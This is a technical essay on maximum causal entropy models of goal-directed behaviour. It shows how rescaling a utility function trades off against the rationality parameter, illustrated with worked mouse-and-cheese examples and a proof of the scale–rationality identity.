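# Scale invariance in maximum causal entropy models of goal-directed behaviour

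## Utility functions, random choice and the prediction of behaviour

A maximum causal entropy (MCE) model is a statistical model of how an agent would act if it pursued a given goal and were otherwise as random as possible. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the framework in 2010 for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Researchers have since also used it to study how far a system pursues a goal at all. The model represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. These numbers have no natural unit in decision theory, so doubling them all leaves every preference unchanged. But doubling them can change the behaviour that the model predicts, and any measure of goal-directedness based on that prediction then changes too.

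### Goals as predictions

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) tied the attribution of beliefs and desires to prediction. An observer using what he calls the intentional strategy treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and in a limited way even on thermostats.

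Dennett also considers a case that seems to make the criterion empty. Someone could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to fit, so ascribing them adds no predictive power. An ascribed goal has to improve on the prediction an observer could make without it. He adds that an observer is free to adopt the strategy or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. If so, a measure of how well it succeeds should depend on the behaviour and the goal, not on the observer's choice of notation.

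Predictions of behaviour can succeed partially. A chess player typically has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are any good. As Dennett notes, assuming that the player wants to win seldom identifies a single move, but it greatly shortens the list of likely ones. The assumption therefore gives a probability distribution over moves.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a definition. A variable is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is optimising that function. In their example, a mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Two versions of the mouse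 will serve as examples here. Mouse A always goes to the cheese, and mouse B goes to it with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.

If we assume perfect rationality, the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts mouse A's behaviour perfectly. It fails for mouse B, which turns away one time in five but is plainly not indifferent to cheese. Dennett handles such cases informally by having the observer start from ideal rationality and "revise[] downward as circumstances dictate". A quantitative treatment requires an explicit rule for this revision, in the form of a model of what behaviour a utility function predicts at each level of competence.

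### What a utility function fixes

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the choices show how they rank the drinks, and any numbers in the same order fit those choices equally well. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, answered this doubt by looking at choices between gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries.

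The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last as holiday destinations. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and it gets 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

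Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in circles. Whenever one prospect ranks between two others, some lottery between those two must be better than it and some other lottery between them worse, so no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it settles the choice. Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries must leave their order alone. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds to the list that the agent must treat a lottery over lotteries like the simple lottery with the same final odds. Such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

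EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The theorem also settles how much freedom remains in U. Any two functions that represent the agent's preferences in this way differ at most by a positive factor and an added constant:

U′ = x·U + y, with x greater than 0.

Substituting U′ into the formula for expected utility gives x·EU(A) + y, which orders the acts exactly as EU(A) does. Nonlinear changes to the utilities can reorder the acts even when they keep the outcomes in order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it. Doubling the utilities gives 10 against 8, so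 taking the umbrella is still better. Changing the original utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order but makes leaving the umbrella better, by 4.4 to 4.

Like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, utility has a zero and a unit that are set by convention. Twenty degrees Celsius is not meaningfully twice ten degrees, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times that between Bangkok and Cardiff on either of the traveller's scales. The factor x, which multiplies all utility differences, is the scale of a utility function. It must be positive to preserve preferences, since a negative factor turns the best outcome into the worst.

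The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, so the mouse's utilities for its two outcomes represent little more than which one it prefers. Utilities of +2 and −2, or of 1 and 0, represent the same preference for cheese as +1 and −1.

The construction recovers utilities from preferences that never waver. For example, the traveller chooses Bangkok whenever the lottery is even slightly worse. The axioms do not determine how often an agent with those preferences would choose the worse option by mistake, so a model of imperfect choice has to add a separate assumption about how often this happens.

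### Policies and their randomness

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the cheese is on the left, Mouse B's policy gives moving left a probability of 0.8 and moving right a probability of 0.2. The uniform policy gives every available action the same probability.

For agents that act repeatedly, the usual setting is a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. There is also a horizon T, the number of steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the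 current state and action. A policy π then has the expected return

G(π) = E( Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ), summed over the steps t,

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. The discounted sum of rewards plays the part of the utility function, and the expected return is its expected utility. The mouse with the cheese is the smallest case, with one state observed and one decision taken. Mouse A has an expected utility of 1, mouse B has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a mouse that follows the uniform policy has 0.

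Entropy measures how random a distribution is:

H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the possible results.

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of −(0.5 · log 0.5 + 0.5 · log 0.5) = 0.693. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy over a given set of outcomes.

The matter becomes less simple when an agent takes several decisions and the world responds between them. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the decisions one at a time, each conditioned only on what is known when the agent makes it:

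H(actions ‖ states) = E( −Σ γᵗ · log π(aₜ | sₜ) ).

Gleave and Toyer discount the sum to keep it consistent with discounted returns. MacDermott and colleagues leave the discount out, which makes no difference for a single decision.

Causal entropy conditions each decision only on the past, because later states are not known when the decision is made. Suppose that a mouse at a fork chooses the left or right tunnel by tossing a fair coin. Its decision has an entropy of 0.693 nats. An analyst who conditions the decision on the whole sequence of states, including later ones, will find an entropy of 0, because the tunnel in which the mouse ends up reveals its choice. This calculation uses information that the mouse could not have had, and so makes a random choice appear fully determined.

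Measuring the entropy of the entire history, states and actions together, fails in another way. Suppose one tunnel leads to a fixed chamber and the other leads to either of two chambers with equal chance. The history is more varied when the mouse takes the second tunnel, so the policy that maximises the entropy of histories enters it with probability 2/3. This preference comes from the randomness of the tunnels, not from the mouse's goals. Gleave and Toyer warn that the ordinary entropy of histories introduces this bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy leaves out the environment's randomness, so the policy that maximises it chooses each tunnel with probability 1/2. The two methods agree when every action has a certain result.

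### The most random policy that fits

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that, among all the probability distributions consistent with what one knows, one should choose the one with the highest entropy. The informal argument for this principle of maximum entropy is that any other choice assumes regularities for which there is no evidence. Gleave and Toyer present a formal argument as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities, and an adversary picks the true distribution from those consistent with the known facts. Her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome. The maximum entropy distribution minimises her worst-case expected loss.

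Suppose the mouse has a third option, staying where it is, with a utility of 0, and an observer knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.5. Many policies fit this. For example, the mouse may go to the cheese half the time and otherwise stay, or it may go to the cheese three times in four and otherwise run away. The most random policy that fits gives probabilities of 0.616 to approaching, 0.268 to staying and 0.116 to running away, with an entropy of 0.901. A forecaster who announces these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.901 whichever of the fitting policies the mouse follows. A forecaster who predicts the half-and-half policy gives running away a probability of 0, so her loss is infinite if the mouse ever does it.

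In those numbers each step up of one unit in utility multiplies the probability by about 2.3. A constant ratio of this kind is no accident. To maximise entropy while holding expected utility at a set value, one adds the constraint to the entropy with a multiplier β and looks for the point where small changes in the probabilities no longer help. There log p(a) must equal β·U(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials, and dividing so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

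π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′.

This is the exponential or softmax rule, also called a Boltzmann policy because Boltzmann's formula for the energies of molecules has the same form. For a single decision, Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. For a sequence of decisions, it is a "soft" value, computed backwards from the last step, that accounts for the agent choosing with the same randomness later. The value of arriving in a state is (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q), a smoothed version of the largest Q available there, which approaches the true maximum as β grows. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process exactly one maximum entropy policy exists for each expected utility the agent could attain, and that it always has this soft-optimal form.

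The number β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the policy is uniform. As β increases, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and in the limit it selects only those. A negative β describes an agent that avoids what the utility function rewards. Dennett's downward revision from ideal rationality then amounts to lowering β.

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two actions in the same situation are exp(β · difference in Q), so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. Orseau and colleagues (2018), who pursued the same question by other means, instead assumed an "ε-greedy" agent, which takes the best action except for a fixed share of occasions when it picks at random. Such an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. The softmax rule seems closer to how animals and people err, but the maximum entropy argument for it requires only that expected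 utility is all the observer knows. The rule is also practical for studying humans, who often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks. As Gleave and Toyer point out, no sequence of actions is impossible under it, so the model can treat a poor choice as a random mistake.

In the single-decision formula, β appears only multiplied by a utility, and the agent's preferences do not fix the unit of utility. The value of β therefore depends on the unit chosen.

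### Scoring a prediction

It remains to say how well a model predicts. Predictive accuracy is the expected natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the agent's actual actions. If the agent follows the policy π and the model is the policy q, then

accuracy = E( Σ log q(action | what the agent knew) ),

where the average runs over the behaviour that π produces. The value is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model gave probability 1 to everything the agent did. With a record of behaviour instead of a known policy, one averages over the recorded decisions, which, as MacDermott and colleagues note, gives an unbiased estimate.

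For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an accuracy of −0.325, the best possible without foreseeing individual tosses. A forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693. A forecast of 0.99 scores −0.470, because each rare tail now lowers the score sharply, and a forecaster who declares heads certain falls to minus infinity at the first tail. Both timid and overconfident predictions lower the score, so in a model of behaviour too large a β can do as much harm as too small a one, even when the goal is right.

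Predictive accuracy alone would count Dennett's lectern as goal-directed, so MacDermott and colleagues subtract the accuracy of the uniform policy, which is −log n for a decision among n actions. They base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on the difference. A lectern has only one available action, so the uniform policy already predicts it with certainty (log 1 = 0), and attributing to it a desire to stay at the centre of the world adds no accuracy. This baseline is still more lenient than Dennett's, because he compares the intentional strategy with whatever the observer already knew, while they compare it with chance. Assuming that a stone wants to reach low ground predicts that it will roll downhill every time much better than a uniform guess over directions does, although nobody needs that assumption to foresee where the stone will go.

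## Why doubling a utility function changes the predicted behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, fitting the utility function to observed behaviour also sets its unit. If someone uses the same formula with a utility function supplied from outside, nothing sets the unit, so the predictions depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Weights as multipliers

The observer first describes each state and action with numbers called features. For a driver, these might be the length of a road and the number of turns. The mouse needs only one feature, f, which is +1 when it gets the cheese and −1 when it does not. If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, its expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature averages. A model that reproduces the agent's feature averages therefore has the same expected return as the agent, whatever the true weights are.

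Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that usually no optimal policy has the observed averages, while many random ones do, so matching the averages does not determine the policy. Mouse B has a feature average of 0.6. A positive weight on f makes always approaching the cheese optimal, with an average of 1, and a negative weight makes always avoiding it optimal, with an average of −1. A weight of zero makes every policy optimal, so it gives no prediction. One random policy with the right average approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. Another always approaches cheese on the left and approaches it on the right with probability 0.6. The first has an entropy of 0.500 and the second 0.337, so the maximum entropy principle selects the first.

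Ziebart and colleagues show the practical value of this with a simulated hovering helicopter. They recorded five noisy flights of 100 steps each. A rival method, which relies on finding a cost function that makes the recorded flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy model matches the flights' average performance by construction, even though they were not optimal.

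To find the most random policy with the right averages, one attaches a multiplier wᵢ to each constraint and adds the constraints to the entropy. The result is the Lagrangian

Λ = H(actions ‖ states) + Σ wᵢ · (E(Fᵢ) − F̂ᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the total of feature i over an episode, E(Fᵢ) its average under the model and F̂ᵢ its average in the data. A further multiplier for each state keeps the probabilities there summing to one. In a problem with a single decision, a small increase in π(a | s) changes the entropy at the rate −log π(a | s) − 1 and the constraint terms at the rate Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(s, a), both times the probability of the state. At the maximum these rates must add up to the same number for every action in the state. As with a constraint on expected utility, the result is the softmax rule, now with Σ wᵢ · fᵢ in the place of β times utility. The problem contained no reward, only averages to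 match, but its multipliers act as the weights of a reward function.

With several decisions, each action also affects what comes later. Gleave and Toyer work out the derivative for this case. The exponent then contains, besides the features of the present step, the weighted features and the entropy that the agent can expect from all later steps:

Qₜ(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + E( Σ (w·f − log π) over later steps, given s and a ),

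where w·f is short for the weighted sum. Computing this directly would mean averaging over a number of futures that grows exponentially with the horizon. A substitution avoids that. Let Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp Qₜ(s, a), so that log π = Qₜ − Vₜ. At the next step, Q minus log π then equals V whichever action the agent takes there, and the whole future reduces to the expected V of the next state:

Qₜ(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + E( Vₜ₊₁(next state) )

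Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) ).

At the last step, Q is w·f, and the calculation works backwards from there. With discounting, γ multiplies the expected V. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. They also note that the relative magnitudes of the Q values control how random the policy is. Unlike an optimal policy, which depends only on which Q is largest, this policy also depends on how much the Q values differ.

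The algorithm fits each weight using the slope of the fitting objective, which is the observed feature average minus the model's. It raises the weight when the model's average is too low and lowers it when the average is too high. For the mouse, a weight w gives a model average of (eʷ − e⁻ʷ)/(eʷ + e⁻ʷ), or tanh w. This equals mouse B's average of 0.6 at w = log 2 ≈ 0.693, where the model approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. No finite weight gives mouse A's average of 1. The theorem of Ziebart and colleagues assumes that every action has positive probability, but mouse A never turns away, so its fitted weight grows without limit.

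One can also choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. This gives the same answer when rewards are linear and there is plenty of data. Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching*, tried both methods on a model of drivers who divide their attention between two tasks. They found similar results on a large simulated data set but clear differences on small sets and on real data. The choice of method does not affect the question of units, because both methods use the weights and features only through their products.

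### How the data set the unit

Suppose the observer records the mouse's feature as +2 and −2. Mouse B's average is now 1.2, and the policies that match it are exactly those that averaged 0.6 on the old feature. The entropy does not depend on the features, so the same policy solves the problem. Because the product of weight and feature must stay the same, the weight falls from 0.693 to 0.347.

Changing a feature's unit does not change the predicted behaviour if the feature's weight is rescaled to match. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) uses the method to model route preferences from over 100,000 miles of taxi driving. If route length is a feature of such a model, changing from miles to kilometres multiplies the feature by 1.609 and divides its weight by 1.609, so the predicted routes stay the same.

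A weight measures how much the highest attainable entropy falls, in nats, per unit increase in the required average of the feature. Requiring mouse B's model to have an average of 0.61 instead of 0.60 lowers that entropy by about 0.007, which is 0.693 times 0.01. With the doubled feature, the same change in behaviour counts as 0.02 units and the weight is half as large, so the entropy falls by the same amount.

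A penalty on large weights breaks this compensation. Such penalties are common, and they are justified because a feature average from a handful of recordings is uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for this uncertainty leads to a penalty on the weights. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replace the weighted sum with a neural network and add a "weight decay" term to the logarithm of the probability of the data. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) adds the same kind of term as a prior probability for the network's parameters.

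Subtracting a penalty of w²/4 per decision from the predictive accuracy lowers the best weight for mouse B from 0.693 to 0.415, and the predicted probability of approaching the cheese from 0.8 to 0.696. With the doubled feature, the best weight under the same penalty is 0.293 and the probability is 0.763. For mouse A, the penalty makes the best weight finite, but the predicted probability of approach is 0.815 with the original feature and 0.923 with the doubled one. The predictions differ because a doubled feature needs only half the weight to produce a given policy, and so incurs a quarter of the penalty. Such a penalty amounts to a prior belief that weights are small in whatever units the features have. Its effect fades as recordings accumulate, and an observer can reduce the arbitrariness by first putting all features into comparable units, but with little data the choice of unit affects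 the prediction even in the fitted model.

### Supplying the utility function from outside

Measuring goal-directedness reverses the task, because the observer now states the utility function U in advance and asks how well it predicts behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues describe an approach they call naive, which replaces the weighted sum Σ wᵢ · fᵢ with U and scores the resulting policy. This is the softmax rule with β fixed at 1. They say that people often do this with nonlinear utilities in deep inverse reinforcement learning, citing Wulfmeier and colleagues, but the precedent fits only in part. Wulfmeier and colleagues do replace the weighted sum with a network. Gleave and Toyer note that a nonlinear reward loses the justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, although the method still seems to work well in practice. But training still determines how large the network's rewards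 are. The network's error signal is the difference between how often the demonstrator visits each state and how often the model does. If the network can multiply its whole output by a constant, as any network with a linear last layer can, then training without weight decay can settle only where the demonstrator's average total reward equals the model's. That condition sets the reward's unit, just as the constraint on the mouse's feature did.

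A utility function stated in advance has no parameter to adjust, so no condition of this kind holds. For mouse B and the utilities +1 and −1, the softmax rule with β = 1 gives a policy that approaches with probability 0.881 and has an expected utility of 0.762. This is the most random policy with that expected utility, but mouse B's expected utility is 0.6. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 raises the probability to 0.982, even though the mouse and its preferences are the same.

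In *Reward Advancement*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) ask which extra rewards would lead public transport passengers to spread themselves differently over the network. They maximise causal entropy subject to a given expected reward, so the solution should contain a multiplier for that constraint. The softmax they print has none, which amounts to setting it to 1. In their opening example, two routes have rewards of 4 and 1, and the better route is chosen with probability 0.8. If this is a single choice between two routes, a softmax with multiplier 1 gives 0.953, and reaching 0.8 takes a multiplier of 0.462. The 0.8 appears to be the better route's reward divided by the sum of the two rewards. Doubling both rewards would not change that ratio, but adding 1 to each would change it to 0.714. In their study of Shenzhen's buses and subway, Wu and colleagues learn the passengers' rewards from data,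 so the scale of the learned rewards accounts for the missing multiplier.

Other papers write the multiplier explicitly. *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (2018) gives the maximum entropy distribution as exp(αR)/Z, where R is the reward, α is the multiplier and Z is the sum that normalises the probabilities. While R is still being learned, α is redundant, because halving R undoes a doubling of α. Once R is fixed, only α can compensate for the choice of unit for the reward.

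### The identity between scale and rationality

The number α plays the role of the rationality parameter β. For a single decision, β and U appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. With several decisions, this needs a proof because the soft values also depend on β. MacDermott and colleagues state the result as a lemma, but their proof has small notational errors, and the argument is short enough to restate here.

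Write Qₜ[β, U] and Vₜ[β, U] for the soft values at step t, computed with rationality β and utility function U, where U is the sum of a utility Uₜ for each step. For β other than zero they satisfy

Qₜ[β, U](s, a) = E( Uₜ + Vₜ₊₁[β, U](next state), given s and a )

Vₜ[β, U](s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp( β · Qₜ[β, U](s, a) ),

and at the last step n, Q is the expected value of Uₙ alone. The policy is proportional to exp(β · Q). The claim is that for any number x other than zero, and at every step,

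Qₜ[β, xU] = x · Qₜ[xβ, U].

The equation holds at the last step because the left side is the expected value of x·Uₙ, which is x times the expected value of Uₙ, and Q at that step does not depend on the rationality parameter.

Now suppose the claim holds at step t+1. Then

Vₜ₊₁[β, xU] = (1/β) · log Σ exp( β · x · Qₜ₊₁[xβ, U] )

= x · (1/(xβ)) · log Σ exp( xβ · Qₜ₊₁[xβ, U] )

= x · Vₜ₊₁[xβ, U].

Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

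Qₜ[β, xU] = E( x·Uₜ + x·Vₜ₊₁[xβ, U] ) = x · Qₜ[xβ, U],

so the claim holds at step t as well, and by repetition at every step back to the beginning.

The exponent in the policy for xU at rationality β is β · Qₜ[β, xU], which equals xβ · Qₜ[xβ, U]. This is also the exponent in the policy for U at rationality xβ, so the two policies are the same. If x or β is zero, both are uniform. The proof also covers negative x, so reversing the sign of the utilities has the same effect as reversing the sign of β. Observing behaviour alone is therefore not enough to separate an agent's rationality from the size of its utilities.

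Another way to see the result is to ask what a soft-optimal policy maximises. Among all policies it has the highest value of

β · E(U) + H(actions ‖ states).

Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy as a bonus that rewards the agent for randomising. The bonus is measured in nats and does not change when U does, so doubling U doubles the goal's weight relative to the bonus.

When behaviour takes several steps, doubling the utility function can change which action the model predicts is more likely, rather than only sharpening the prediction, even though the preferences stay the same. Suppose a mouse can eat a piece of cheese worth 1.2 on the spot, which ends the episode, or enter a chamber where it then chooses between a piece worth 1 and nothing. A perfectly rational mouse eats the piece worth 1.2, whatever the unit of utility. In the soft-optimal model with β = 1, the chamber is worth log(e¹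 + e⁰) = 1.313, more than 1.2, because the further choice carries an entropy bonus, so the mouse enters with probability 0.528. If all the utilities double and β stays at 1, eating on the spot is worth 2.4 and the chamber is worth log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127. The probability of entering falls to 0.432, so the mouse is now more likely to eat on the spot.

### Adding a constant

Changing the arbitrary zero of a utility function, unlike changing its arbitrary unit, does not affect the predicted behaviour if the same constant k is added to the total utility of every episode. Every Q in a given situation then rises by k, which multiplies each term in the softmax by exp(βk), and this factor cancels. The invariance that MacDermott and colleagues prove for their measure covers adding such a constant.

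Adding a constant k to the utility of every step also leaves the predictions unchanged if all episodes have the same length, since n steps add n·k to every total. If episodes vary in length, it changes the goal. Suppose one tunnel leads to the cheese in one step and another in three, with no choices along the way, and the cheese has a utility of 1. At β = 1, the model gives each tunnel a probability of 0.5. Adding 1 to the utility of every step makes the totals 2 and 4, and the probability of the longer tunnel rises to 0.881. Subtracting 1 instead makes the totals 0 and −2, and that probability falls to 0.119. The preference arises because the totals change by different amounts, not because of the softmax rule, so a perfectly rational mouse would also go from indifference to a strict preference.

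The algorithm of Wulfmeier and colleagues has episodes of this kind, since they end when the agent reaches its goal. In such a problem, the utility per step can even determine whether a solution exists. Suppose a mouse beside the cheese can either eat it, for a utility of 1, or run a lap and return to the same choice, for a utility of k, with no limit on the number of laps. At β = 1, the value V of standing there must satisfy exp V = exp 1 + exp(k) · exp V, and the probability of eating is 1 − exp(k). When k = −1, this probability is 0.632, and adding 0.5 to the utility of every step lowers it to 0.393. When k is zero or more, the equation has no solution, because the sum over all possible numbers of laps diverges.

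Gleave and Toyer name rescaling and potential shaping as changes to a reward that never affect the optimal policy. Of the two, only potential shaping also leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged. It assigns a number to every state and adds to the utility of each step the number of the next state minus that of the present one. Over an episode, everything cancels except the first and last numbers. If all final states have the number 0, every episode from a given start therefore gains the same constant, which does not affect the predictions.

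### Two mice at β = 1

For the mouse with the cheese, both the model and its accuracy are simple enough to write out. If the utilities are +x and −x and β is 1, the logarithm of the predicted probability is x − log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) for approaching and −x − log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) for turning away. A mouse whose expected utility on the original scale is u then gives the model a predictive accuracy of

x · u − log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

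Mouse A has u = 1 and mouse B has u = 0.6.

| Utilities multiplied by | Predicted probability of approach | Accuracy for mouse A | Accuracy for mouse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform policy) | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | −0.313 | −0.513 |
| 0.693 | 0.800 | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.881 | −0.127 | −0.527 |
| 2 | 0.982 | −0.018 | −0.818 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | −1.600 |

Doubling the original utilities raises the accuracy for mouse A from −0.127 to −0.018 but lowers it for mouse B from −0.527 to −0.818. The fixed-β score, which subtracts the uniform policy's accuracy of −0.693, rises from 0.566 to 0.675 for mouse A and falls from 0.166 to −0.125 for mouse B. On the doubled scale, the hypothesis that mouse B wants the cheese predicts its behaviour less well than a uniform guess, even though the mouse goes to the cheese four times in five.

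Doubling the utility function raises the logarithm of the predicted probability by 0.109 when a mouse approaches and lowers it by 1.891 when a mouse turns away. The two effects balance for a mouse that turns away about 5.4 per cent of the time. Mouse A never turns away, so every increase in scale improves the model's accuracy for it, though by less and less as the accuracy approaches its maximum of zero. Mouse B turns away 20 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy for mouse B is highest when the utilities are multiplied by 0.693, where the model's expected utility matches the mouse's, so the original utilities are already slightly too large. Beyond a factor of about 1.64, the model predicts mouse B's behaviour worse than chance. Because rescaling can raise the accuracy for one agent and lower it for another, it can also reverse their order.

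MacDermott and colleagues use the same example to show that the naive method depends on scale, but their figures mix the two mice. They report mouse A's accuracies, −0.13 for U and −0.018 for 2U, but the value they give for their own measure, MEG, is mouse B's, 0.19 on both scales. Mouse A's MEG is 0.69. The slip does not affect their argument that the naive score depends on scale, but it hides the fact that the direction of the effect differs between the mice. They write that the naive method would rate the mouse as more goal-directed towards 2U than towards U. This is true of mouse A, which always goes to the cheese, but not of mouse B, which goes four times in five.

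## How the choice of unit distorts comparisons between agents and between goals

Doubling the utilities raises the model's accuracy for mouse A and lowers it for mouse B, but the model predicts mouse A better at every positive scale. The order of their fixed-β scores can reverse only if the mice have different utility functions or environments, or if the observer writes their utilities in different units. This follows from a short formula for predictive accuracy.

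### Accuracy and expected utility

Take a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps n, and a soft-optimal model with a rationality parameter β other than zero. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to action a in state s is

log q(a | s) = β · Qₜ(s, a) − β · Vₜ(s),

where Qₜ is the expected utility of the present step plus the expected soft value of the next state. An agent in the same environment reaches next states with the same probabilities that the model uses. Averaging over the agent's behaviour therefore gives, for each step,

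E( log q(aₜ | sₜ) ) = β · E(Uₜ) + β · E(Vₜ₊₁) − β · E(Vₜ),

where Vₜ is now short for the soft value of the state the agent is in at step t, and V after the last step is zero. When we add up the steps, every V except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and these cancel. What remains is

accuracy = β · E(U) − β · E(V₁).

The first term contains the agent's expected utility. The second contains the soft value of the starting state, which depends on the utility function, the environment and β. This soft value does not depend on the agent, because the environment determines the starting state before the agent acts.

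Gleave and Toyer use the same cancellation when they fit rewards to demonstrations. They include a discount factor, so the formula holds if we discount both the utilities and the log probabilities. They also caution that a finite record of behaviour may not match the environment's probabilities exactly. If a mouse enters a tunnel that leads to one of two chambers at random, and lands in the better one every time, its recorded utility is higher than the expected utility in the formula. The discrepancy shrinks as the record grows.

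In the mouse and cheese example, β = 1 and utilities of +1 and −1 give a starting value of log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 1.127. The formula gives mouse A an accuracy of 1 − 1.127 = −0.127 and mouse B an accuracy of 0.6 − 1.127 = −0.527. Both match the values computed from the predicted probabilities.

With only one decision, no soft values cancel, so this does not test the main step. A better test is the mouse that can either eat a piece of cheese worth 1.2 on the spot or enter a chamber and choose between a piece worth 1 and nothing. Its starting value at β = 1 is log(exp 1.2 + exp 1.313) = 1.951. A mouse that always enters and takes the piece worth 1 should therefore have an accuracy of 1 − 1.951 = −0.951. The model assigns probability 0.528 to entering and 0.731 to then taking the cheese, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.951.

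### Agents with the same goal in the same environment

When two agents share a utility function and an environment, the second term of the formula is the same for both, so their accuracies differ by β times the difference in their expected utilities. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number x multiplies the difference in accuracy by x but does not change their ranking. Mouse A's accuracy exceeds mouse B's by 0.2 when the utilities are ±0.5, by 0.4 when they are ±1 and by 0.8 when they are ±2.

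The size of the gap therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does the ratio of two scores. Mouse A's fixed-β score is 3.4 times mouse B's at ±1 and 2.1 times at ±0.5, while at ±2 mouse B's score is negative. Ratios of gaps are the same on every scale, as they are for temperatures. For example, if a third mouse follows the uniform policy, the gap between A and B is always two thirds of the gap between B and the third mouse.

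Someone who tracks one system through training, always with the same reward and environment, can thus trust the direction in which a fixed-β score changes. But the score then contains no information about the system beyond its expected utility. A mouse that always approaches cheese on the left and approaches it on the right with probability 0.6 gets the same 0.166 as mouse B, because both have an expected utility of 0.6. Ranking by expected utility would therefore give the same order without the entropy model.

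The guarantee for the fixed-β score also requires every state at a given step to have the same number of available actions. Otherwise the accuracy of the uniform policy, which the score subtracts, depends on where the agent goes. A mouse that eats on the spot makes one two-way choice, while the mouse that enters the chamber and takes the piece worth 1 makes two, so the uniform policy predicts the second mouse's actions less accurately. At the original scale the first mouse scores −0.058 and the second 0.435. Multiplying the utilities by four changes the scores to 0.316 and 0.210, which reverses the order. Giving the first mouse an idle second decision, with two actions that have no effect, fixes this. At the original scale the first mouse then scores 0.248 and the second 0.048. The first mouse has the higher expected utility and stays ahead at every positive scale.

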